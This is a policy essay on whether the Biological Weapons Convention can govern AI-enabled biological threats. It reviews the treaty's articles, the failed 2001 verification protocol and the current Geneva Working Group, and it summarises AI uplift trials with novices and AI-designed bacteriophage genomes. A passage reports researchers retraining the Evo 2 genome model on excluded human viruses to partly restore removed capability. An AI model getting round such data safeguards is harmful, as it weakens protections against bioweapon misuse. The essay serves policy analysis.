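# The Biological Weapons Convention and other international options for governing AI-enabled biological threats

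## What the Biological Weapons Convention does and what AI changes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses, other organisms or the toxins they produce to cause disease or poisoning. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw the possession of an entire category of weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 States Parties, or countries legally bound by it. Israel and a few other countries are not parties.

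The Biological Weapons Convention has only fifteen articles, which negotiators wrote before genetic engineering existed as an industry. AI systems can now answer specialist questions about laboratory work, propose new proteins and draft the complete genome of a simple virus. This raises the question of whether a fifty-year-old treaty between states can deal with such help, through a new protocol or otherwise, or whether another international arrangement would work better.

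The ban on using biological weapons is older than the ban on having them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but many governments reserved a right to retaliate in kind, and several kept programmes for that purpose. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which governments found harder to give up. President Nixon renounced the American biological programme in November 1969, the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971, and governments agreed on a text within months. A common explanation for the speed is that military planners at the time thought biological weapons were slow and unreliable, so governments felt they were giving up little and saw less need to check on one another.

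### What the treaty requires

Under Article I, the Convention's central ban, each State Party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic ...". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers call the first part the general-purpose criterion because it depends on what an agent is for, and on whether its type and quantity fit that purpose, rather than on a list of forbidden organisms.

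Whether a stock of botulinum toxin breaches the Convention depends on its size and purpose. The toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject minute amounts of it to relax muscles in spasm. A company that makes enough for patients complies with the Convention. A government would breach it by holding more of the same toxin than any health service could use, with no protective research to explain the amount.

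Because the criterion does not depend on a list of agents, it covers new organisms without amendment. In 1986 the States Parties affirmed that Article I covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones. It is therefore already illegal for a state to make or keep a virus designed with AI for a hostile purpose. How the Convention applies to the AI model itself is less clear, because a model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and a general research tool is hardly equipment "designed" for hostile use. On an ordinary reading, a state that used a model to develop a weapon would violate the ban on development, but merely possessing the model would not breach the Convention.

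The other articles that matter here do the following:

- Article III forbids States Parties to transfer the banned items to any recipient whatsoever, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.
- Article IV requires each State Party to take any necessary measures, under its own constitution, to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This is the route by which the ban reaches individuals, universities and companies.
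- Article V commits States Parties to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises over the Convention's aims or application.
- Article VI lets a State Party that suspects a breach complaint to the United Nations Security Council, and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Each of the five permanent members can veto one.
- Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and asks states to carry out the Convention without hampering each other's economic and technological development.
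- Article XI allows any State Party to propose an amendment. Once a majority has accepted it, the amendment binds the states that accepted it, and it binds each remaining state only when that state accepts too.
- Article XII provides for a conference to review how the Convention is working, taking account of new scientific and technological developments. States have made this a regular event, roughly every five years, and the tenth Review Conference is due in 2027.

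Articles III and X are in tension. A government can cite Article III to justify restricting exports of laboratory equipment, while one that cannot buy the equipment can cite Article X to object. Governments could easily have the same dispute over access to AI models.

### What the Convention lacks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors or organisation of its own, and it does not require states to declare their laboratories, stocks or research. The later Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, mandatory declarations and a permanent organisation in The Hague with several hundred employees. The BWC's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has a staff of four inside the United Nations' disarmament office in Geneva. The unit prepares meetings, helps states with national laws and collects paperwork, but it has no authority to check whether the paperwork is accurate.

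Reporting under the convention consists mainly of confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on laboratories, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and similar matters. States Parties agreed in 1986 to exchange these reports, but the commitment is political rather than legal, and a large share of states submit nothing in any given year.

After joining the Convention, the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, even though it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official copies. Other states had suspicions but no procedure that could settle them, and Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The complaint procedure in Article VI has also done little to settle suspicions. Russia used it in 2022 to make allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, but the Security Council voted down its proposal for an investigation.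 An attempt to add a verification protocol ended without agreement in 2001, and a Working Group in Geneva is now discussing how to strengthen the Convention.

### Three kinds of system, and whom each might help

At least three kinds of system are often grouped together as "AI and biology." The differences between them matter for governance because each kind helps different people and is controlled by different people.

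General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. They can explain a method, find relevant literature and suggest why an experiment failed. This can help people who lack training, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. Experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to start working in an unfamiliar one, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed.

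Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or propose new sequences. Their output is a string of letters, useful only to someone who can make the molecule, test it and interpret the result, so these tools mostly help trained scientists and organisations with laboratories. Language models can refuse requests that look malicious, but design tools lack this safeguard because they receive only a sequence, with no stated intention. Developers have instead tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a large genome model, excluded viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues describe later work in which researchers retrained the model on such viruses and restored a modest part of what the exclusion had removed.

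Automated laboratories use robots to carry out experiments, and language models increasingly write the robots' instructions. In three validation experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a commercial liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts from an OpenAI model. Automation could in time replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks. For now it helps most those who already own such equipment or have permission to use it. They include insiders, who worry security specialists because they already have access to secure facilities.

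Chan and colleagues argue that a well-resourced government may gain least from AI in relative terms, since it already employs specialists, but that even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms when it adds to proprietary data and advanced facilities. Although the Convention was written with governments in mind, public discussion focuses on lone amateurs, and publicly available studies contain almost nothing about what AI would add to a state programme.

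### What the experiments with novices found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task when they have help from AI. The first worrying evidence came from written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised troubleshooting questions, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. An organiser of the laboratory trial discussed below reports in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

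Early studies of people using the models had less dramatic results. Chan and colleagues report two of them. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage over the internet. An exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model. In a 2026 comparison, however, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone across eight sets of tasks that could be done entirely on a computer.

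None of this involved laboratory work. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with that work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous biological exchanges. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, from handling a pipette to producing a stand-in virus, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.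 The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a gap small enough to easily arise by chance. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. This difference fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

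Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task like these about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower success rate with AI and one more than two and a half times as high. The team chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which would be a little surprising if the models were no use. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account of the trial, also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

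The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for these people and these models, but its results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the steps separately, so it does not show that even the successful participants could have completed a whole project. The trial did not include trained scientists, so it provides no evidence about them.

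The trial's most important limitation for policy is its date. It ran from June to August 2025 and tested the models available then. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Developers have since replaced all of these models, some of them several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

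How far better models would change the result depends on why the participants failed. One interpretation is that laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it and that no chatbot can supply. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reports a second cause, which researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found by reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks.

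They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before joining them. The choice needs only a computer, so a good model should get it right. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded in the lab, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had started the lab work with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the first count.

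Rodriguez and colleagues concede that the people who went wrong earlier might have failed at the bench anyway. I expect some would have, since those who chose correctly were probably more able or careful, so 41% is best read as a ceiling. The recount does not change the headline comparison, because the same number of people in each group finished. It does change the forecast, because if bad advice was part of the obstacle, better advice removes that part. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly worded questions better. But this is evidence about models, so the size of the effect on people remains a guess until somebody repeats the trial with current systems and real novices.

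### Viruses that a model designed

The evidence on design tools is different because it concerns what a model can produce when experts use it. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first working complete genomes designed by a generative model. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. The team, at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used a small, well-studied phage with 11 genes as its template. It further trained two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, on about 15,000 genomes from the template's family, generated thousands of candidates and filtered them by computer.

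The researchers selected nearly 300 designs and built 285 of them, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), and 16 of those produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. That success rate of roughly one in eighteen is remarkable because a single wrong letter in a genome can be fatal. A mixture of the designed phages also quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives did not. The work is medically promising because doctors would like phages that can keep up with resistant infections.

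The novelty of the viruses is disputed. King and colleagues stress that they differ from every known natural phage, and that one of them uses a component from a distant relative. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in phages, thinks the claim is oversold. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote argues that a model trained heavily on one family and prompted with the opening of one member's genome will produce a reworking of that member. King and colleagues' paper gives this some support, since the models could not reproduce the template at all without the extra training. I find the objection to the novelty claim fair, but it doesn't reassure me as much about risk, because a reworked virus that defeats its host's resistance has gained something useful even if it is closely related to its template.

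The result is still a long way from a weapon. The template is tiny, its host is a harmless laboratory bacterium, and the work took a specialist team that had to develop new computational and laboratory methods. Chan and colleagues point out that designing a working genome is different from designing a dangerous pathogen, which would also need to spread, cause disease and evade the immune system. They know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it works. Xinhua reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, in a commentary published alongside the phage paper, still want the law to require synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA make on orders, which are now largely voluntary.

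### A treaty between states, a capability in private hands

This evidence suggests a moderate and probably growing risk, spread across very different users. Companies and university groups made the AI systems involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide what their language models will answer and who can use them. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had added safeguards against biological and other weapons misuse as a precaution. The Convention did not require companies to add these safeguards and would not stop them from removing them.

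Even a government that wants to act depends on AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies make models that the lab will have to worry about.

Design tools are even more scattered. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one openly available component. Among those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and retrain it, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Some of these tools are also small by AI industry standards, so a rule covering only the largest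 and most expensive models would miss them.

The Convention applies to AI only indirectly. Article III's ban on assistance covers help to states and international organisations, which does not obviously include a company whose chatbot helps a private person. That leaves Article IV, which requires each government to take whatever measures it considers necessary to prevent biological weapons work on its own territory. One state may read this as a duty to license powerful AI models, while another may consider a criminal law from the 1970s sufficient. Other parties can ask questions under Article V, but they have no right to an answer they can verify.

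## How the first attempt at a protocol was built and why it ended in 2001

Article V does not give States Parties a right to answers they can check, and between 1991 and 2001 they tried to create one. They began with a technical study, then negotiated a protocol, and had a complete treaty text by the spring of 2001. The United States rejected it that July. Many of the disputes over the text continue, and the text shows in detail what governments thought a biological verification system would need.

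### The government experts' study

At the Third Review Conference in September 1991, several states wanted work on verification, while others held that compliance with the Convention could not be verified. They compromised on a study limited to science and technology, and the conference set up a group of government experts, open to every State Party, to carry it out. The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired the group, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), which held four sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

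In VEREX's *Report* (1993), the experts assessed 21 possible measures. Some work from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, exchanging declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others require people or instruments on the spot, such as interviews, visual inspection, audits of records, sampling and continuous monitoring. The experts judged each measure by six criteria:

- how much information it provides, of what quality, and what it misses;
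- whether it can tell banned activities from permitted ones;
- whether it can resolve doubts about compliance;
- what technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs;
- what it implies for money, law, safety and organisation;
- how it affects research, industry and commercial secrets.

No single measure could establish whether a state was complying, so the VEREX experts examined five combinations to see whether measures used together achieve more than the sum of their separate results. They stressed that these were examples, not a proposed verification system. Declarations and inspections could reinforce each other because inspectors can compare what they see with what a government declared, and a government that expects an inspection has a reason to declare accurately. VEREX found that some combinations could improve the information or reduce a weakness, but other weaknesses remained,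 and in some cases a combination could make them worse.

The group concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help strengthen the Convention "from the scientific and technical standpoint". This was a much weaker claim than saying that verification would work. The experts also noted that many measures would first require agreed lists of agents, which were hard to draw up.

The most practical evidence came from two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials showed that an inspection need not expose everything, but two trials reported by the countries that ran them could not settle the matter.

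### The Ad Hoc Group

A special conference of the States Parties met in September 1994 to decide what to do with the findings. A working paper from the conference described it as the first opportunity to combine the technical assessment with political considerations. The States Parties agreed to create an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to draft proposals for strengthening the Convention.

Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was cautious. The group was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument. The measures had to be reliable and cover all relevant facilities, but also cost little and be minimally intrusive. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, an Indian negotiator, writes in his chapter of *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, edited by Lele (2025), that the mandate also included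 definitions, confidence-building measures and the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. This breadth helped win agreement in 1994, but it also meant that governments began negotiating with different ideas of what the protocol was for.

The group began negotiating in 1995, again with Tóth as chair. About 55 states took part. From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked disputed language. Varma counts more than 1,000 brackets remaining in early 2001, months before the next Review Conference.

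The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and South Africa wanted Tóth to offer a complete text of his own, according to the Acronym Institute's analyst in Geneva (Rissanen, 2001, *Chair's "Composite Text" for BWC Protocol Out*). China, Iran and Pakistan resisted. Tóth released his 210-page "composite text" on 30 March, keeping what delegations had agreed and proposing compromises on the rest.

### How the 2001 text would have worked

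The composite text combined declarations, visits and investigations, with a new international organisation to run them. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) explained its rules in detail, article by article, in *The Composite Protocol Text*. They supported the protocol, so their verdicts are generous.

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a company makes a livestock vaccine in a high-containment area of 400 square metres, with special ventilation and sealed rooms to keep microbes from escaping. Its country has joined the protocol and must declare 60 facilities. The government is responsible for making the declarations, so the company supplies the information and the ministry sends it to the new organisation by 30 April each year.

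The plant qualifies because its high-containment area exceeds 100 square metres and has produced vaccines. Other annual declarations would have covered:

- national biodefence programmes, meaning government work on protection against biological weapons;
- maximum-containment facilities, which handle the most dangerous organisms;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, again above 100 square metres;
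- certain kinds of work with listed agents and toxins, including some genetic engineering;
- certain plants producing vaccines, micro-organisms or biological pest controls.

Each government would also have made two one-off declarations, one on any offensive programme between 1946 and the date the Convention took effect for that state, and one on defensive work in the ten years before the protocol took effect. The list of agents served only to trigger declarations and did not narrow the general-purpose criterion in Article I. These rules focused on laboratories, organisms, production and defence programmes, and had no separate category for software for designing sequences.

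A country whose ministry sent nothing would lose access to other states' declarations after six months if the missing report was an annual one, or after a year if it was an initial one. The protocol's Executive Council, made up of 51 elected member states, could then add penalties, and two more would follow automatically if the delay continued.

Once declared, the plant could receive a "randomly-selected transparency visit". The organisation could make at most 120 visits of all kinds a year, of which between 60 and 90 would normally be random. A country's chance of selection rose with the number of facilities it declared, but no country could receive more than seven random visits a year. Every country with declared facilities had to receive at least two random visits in five years, and no facility could receive more than three in that time.

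Even if the imaginary country received the maximum of seven visits in a year, its vaccine plant would have only about a 12% chance of being visited. Over five such years the chance would be about 46%, assuming every site was equally likely to be drawn each year, regardless of earlier visits. The visitors would check whether the plant's activities matched its declaration. The government would have to give them enough access to do that, but it would decide which rooms and records they saw. It could also ask them to stay up to two extra days to give technical help.

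**Clarification.** If the organisation's staff noticed that the plant's declared output did not fit the equipment it had listed, their Director-General could ask the government to explain. If the answers did not resolve the problem, the government could offer a visit. If it refused to, the Director-General would report to the Executive Council, which could order one. Another State Party with doubts could use the same procedure or consult the government directly, in which case the government would have to reply within 20 days.

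The rules were less strict for a site that a government had failed to declare. The Director-General could ask for a declaration but could not start the full clarification procedure. Another state could raise the matter, and the suspected government would choose which procedure to answer under. This was a serious weakness, because a state with something to hide would presumably not declare it.

**Investigations.** Only a State Party could ask for an investigation, and the Executive Council could then vote on the request. How hard it was to get one depended on what the requesting state alleged and where. The table uses the thresholds that Pearson and colleagues report. Its last column assumes that all 51 members vote, and the numbers would be lower if some were absent or abstained.

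| What the request concerns | Rule in the Executive Council | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against | 39 to stop it |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes against | 26 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against | 34 to stop it |
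| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to start it |
| Suspected facility, such as the vaccine plant | Goes ahead only if a simple majority approves | 26 to start it |

A neighbour that accused the vaccine plant of making weapons would therefore have had to persuade 26 governments. Western European and similar states would have held 12 of the 51 seats, Africa 11, Latin America and the Caribbean 9, Eastern Europe 7, East Asia and the Pacific 7, and West and South Asia 5, so no region could have approved an investigation alone. This would have protected companies from frivolous accusations, but even a well-founded request would have depended on alliances.

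The investigators would negotiate access with the government, which made the final decision but had to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. If it kept them out of a room, other states would know. The case could then go to the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council. A permanent member could still veto action by the Security Council, but not the investigation itself, which it can veto under Article VI of the Convention.

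The Executive Council would have answered to a conference of all the parties to the protocol, and a Technical Secretariat under the Director-General would have handled declarations and visits. A 57-member committee would have dealt with scientific cooperation under Article X. The protocol would have taken effect once 65 states had ratified it, including a minimum number from each region, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. No single state could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

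### Would it have detected anything?

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the text, even with changes. In his statement, published as Mahley (2001), *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, he first argued that the protocol was a weak means of detection.

The negotiators had borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mahley argued that the comparison failed because chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites, and that they changed constantly. A protocol could therefore cover only a nearly arbitrary selection of them and send visitors to a random sample of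 that selection. Most visits would also be in countries unlikely to be cheating.

The limits on visits support part of this argument. Seven visits a year would reach well under 1% of the several thousand American sites. But Pearson and colleagues write that the random visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations and give the organisation a working knowledge of the world's facilities. Supporters counted on the whole system to deter cheating. A government planning a secret programme would have to keep its declarations consistent, prepare for visitors and risk an investigation if a defector or a foreign intelligence service raised the alarm.

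The two sides judged the protocol by different standards. Mahley asked whether it would expose or deter a determined violator. Pearson and colleagues compared it with the Convention alone, which gives nobody a right to visit anything, and expected confidence to grow over time. A protocol could meet their standard even if it failed Mahley's.

Mahley's criticism is most convincing on routine visits and less convincing on investigations, because investigations would follow a specific suspicion rather than random selection. He claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would fail to produce useful, accurate or complete information, but he gave no details of the analysis behind this. VEREX had been more hopeful about combining measures, though it had not shown that any combination would catch a violator.

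A senior official told reporters in Washington the same day that the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities" (US State Department, 2001). Even if that was true for the United States, a country without spy satellites or a large intelligence service might have gained more from it.

### Commercial and defence secrets

Mahley's second concern was that inspections could harm honest companies. In biotechnology, he said, even an ordinary look around a plant can yield valuable information. A competitor who knew the imaginary vaccine plant's capacity would learn about its market and likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment might reveal why it produces more cheaply than others. The company could cover equipment or close rooms, but outsiders might then ask what it was hiding, and a hostile government or business rival could exploit the suspicion.

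Supporters could point to the host government's control over access, an annex on confidentiality and the trial inspections of the early 1990s. These points answer much of the objection, but the more a host conceals, the less visitors learn, and a visit that reveals nothing of commercial value may not reveal much about compliance either. Mahley thought the protocol text did not strike an acceptable balance between protecting commercial secrets and checking compliance, while its supporters thought a limited visit was still better than none.

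The third dispute was about biodefence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley warned that declarations could expose secrets about how it protected its forces and allies. He also complained that the exemptions in the text would let a violator hide significant work at sites it did not have to declare. Closing those gaps would require countries to declare more, which would expose more American work.

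Under the composite text, governments would have summarised the aims and research of their biodefence programmes and reported, in broad ranges, the quantities of biological material at declared facilities. Pearson and colleagues regarded this as a fair balance between countries with large programmes and countries with small ones. Mahley acknowledged that the biodefence provisions included several elements the United States had demanded. But he did not say publicly which of the remaining details would cause harm, so outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was.

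American opinion on the protocol was divided. Ambassador James Leonard, who had represented the United States in the talks on the Convention itself, testified to a congressional committee in July 2001 alongside Mahley, whose testimony appears in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). Leonard conceded that the protocol had clear flaws but argued that completing it would improve American security.

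### Too weak for some and too intrusive for others

European governments also made the negotiations difficult. According to Varma in Lele's volume, the major ones wanted declarations closely linked to verification visits, while the United States would accept visits to large declared facilities for transparency but not for verification. The composite text was closer to the American position, so the system it proposed was weaker than many Europeans had sought, yet it was still too intrusive for Washington.

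Russia had a practical argument for wanting precise definitions and quantity thresholds, since inspectors find it hard to apply a rule that depends on a facility's purpose. Mahley objected that fixing the meaning of the Convention's terms could narrow the ban while biology was changing quickly. Tóth compromised by repeating the language of Article I and using his other definitions only for running the protocol.

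Russia also opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks, and India feared that hostile states would use natural outbreaks to make false accusations. The Americans wanted a stronger protocol on this point. Mahley argued that states should be able to investigate suspicious outbreaks because the effects of a weapons programme would be among the clearer signs that it existed.

The group split differently over trade. Many Western states coordinate their export controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted internationally agreed criteria for such controls, and some delegations wanted the separate export control groups dissolved. They saw restrictions on biotechnology as a breach of Article X. Mahley replied that the Convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" and ruled out any concession that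 would weaken existing controls.

Tóth's text gave critics of export controls much less than they had sought. Governments would review their transfer laws, consult one another and report their total exports of four kinds of dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and military uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*, the text would not have interfered with national controls or the Australia Group. Yet Mahley's statement shows that in July 2001 some delegations were still demanding an end to parallel controls.

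Mahley also raised a domestic problem. An American president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, and Mahley said the text violated requirements for ratification that his delegation had repeatedly explained, though he did not list them. Even an administration that liked the protocol might therefore have been unable to join it. The text did allow the protocol to take effect without the United States.

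### The collapse

When the Ad Hoc Group's final session opened on 23 July 2001, the protocol appeared to have wide support. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, record statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states that the composite text should be the basis for the political decisions needed to adopt a protocol before the Review Conference that autumn. Two more states spoke in its favour on the morning of 25 July, before Mahley spoke.

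It is uncertain how many of the others would have signed. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, reported that some delegates suspected others of endorsing the text to score "cheap points" before an American rejection that everybody expected. As recently as May, China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had issued a joint statement on the future of the two texts, after Pakistan called for a return to the rolling text and its unresolved brackets. Varma, too, thinks the American announcement concealed obstacles that other countries had raised.

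The public record indicates that the United States ended the negotiation and rejected the whole approach, not only particular clauses. Without that decision the talks would have continued, but the disputes over trade, definitions and investigations could still have prevented consensus.

*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that by the second week of the session, the remaining states had decided against trying to finish a protocol without the United States. Delegates spoke of not wanting to "do a Kyoto", a reference to the climate agreement that other countries had gone ahead with after the United States withdrew its support. A protocol without the United States would not have covered the country with the largest declared biodefence programme and a huge biotechnology industry. The session ended on 17 August without an agreed final report.

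The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed four people in the United States. *Calm After the Storm* (Rissanen, 2001) recounts that the American delegation caused an uproar on the first day by naming countries it accused of pursuing biological weapons, but that the discussions then continued calmly. Delegates worked on a final declaration for nearly three weeks.

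On 7 December, about two hours before the conference was due to finish, the United States proposed language stating that the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate "are hereby terminated". Many governments had reluctantly accepted that the protocol would not be adopted soon, but were unwilling to abolish the body that could one day revive it. The conference had no prospect of agreeing on a final declaration, so it decided by consensus to suspend its work until 11 November 2002.

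When delegates returned, they settled for a programme of annual meetings on less divisive subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous microbes. They did not reconvene the Ad Hoc Group, but its mandate still formally exists. States Parties had created the mandate by a collective decision in 1994, so one government's rejection of the resulting text could not cancel it, and they have never decided to end it.

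In practice this gives supporters of a protocol little more than a legal argument. The group has not met since August 2001, and it could meet again only if States Parties agreed on dates and money, which any determined opponent could prevent. Many governments, including India's, still say they want a legally binding protocol, but the phrase remains contentious. American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding" when the current Working Group discussed verification in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

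## What states are negotiating in Geneva now

The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group in December 2022, and the group has been meeting in Geneva since March 2023. American delegates to the group questioned the words "legally-binding". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, thinks its main achievement was to break a 21-year-old deadlock and put verification back on the agenda. The group can only recommend measures, not adopt a protocol, and the States Parties must then take up its recommendations at a Review Conference or a special conference.

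The mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, the promise to help a State Party endangered by a breach of the Convention;
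- organisation, institutions and money.

The conference also asked for recommendations on setting up two new bodies, one to review science and one to support cooperation under Article X. The group decides everything by consensus, so a single State Party can block a recommendation. It had fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026, sixty in all, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

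### From the first read-through to 93.5%

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from Richard Guthrie, who follows the open meetings and writes daily reports for CBW Events. He also speaks to delegates in the corridors, but much of the bargaining happens in small groups in private.

The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who has chaired the group since August 2024, works from a single draft report, which his secretariat colour-codes. Green marks paragraphs that delegates have agreed in a formal meeting, and yellow marks those they have agreed only in informal consultations. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets mark disputed proposals. Even green text is provisional, because no state has to stand by its earlier agreement if the report as a whole fails.

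By the end of the fourth day of the December 2025 session, delegates were still on their first reading of the draft and had reached page 15 of 29, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). The session closed the next day without a final report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that Meyer announced an extra session in February. The days for it were taken from the two weeks planned for August.

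The February session went better. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the share of text in green or yellow rose from about 60% to 75% in five days, though Meyer warned that the remaining text might be the hardest part. He was visibly annoyed when the Russian delegation described the exercise as merely a "first reading".

Meyer had hoped to start the August session by turning yellow text green, which had been a formality at earlier sessions. But one delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others followed. Meyer asked why delegations sent people to informal consultations if they then rejected the same words in the formal meeting. The pace improved once he divided the hardest subjects among small groups, but this was difficult for delegations with only one person in the room. Australia had been unable to attend all the groups, so at the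 closing meeting it could not immediately accept a compromise on confidence-building measures. It agreed later that afternoon.

By the end of the session, the secretariat counted 93.5% of the text as green or yellow. In an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Meyer also gives a figure of 98.2%, which includes text in brackets. Both figures make agreement look closer than it is, because a phrase such as "by consensus" is a tiny share of the text but can decide who controls a whole institution.

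### A scientific advisory body

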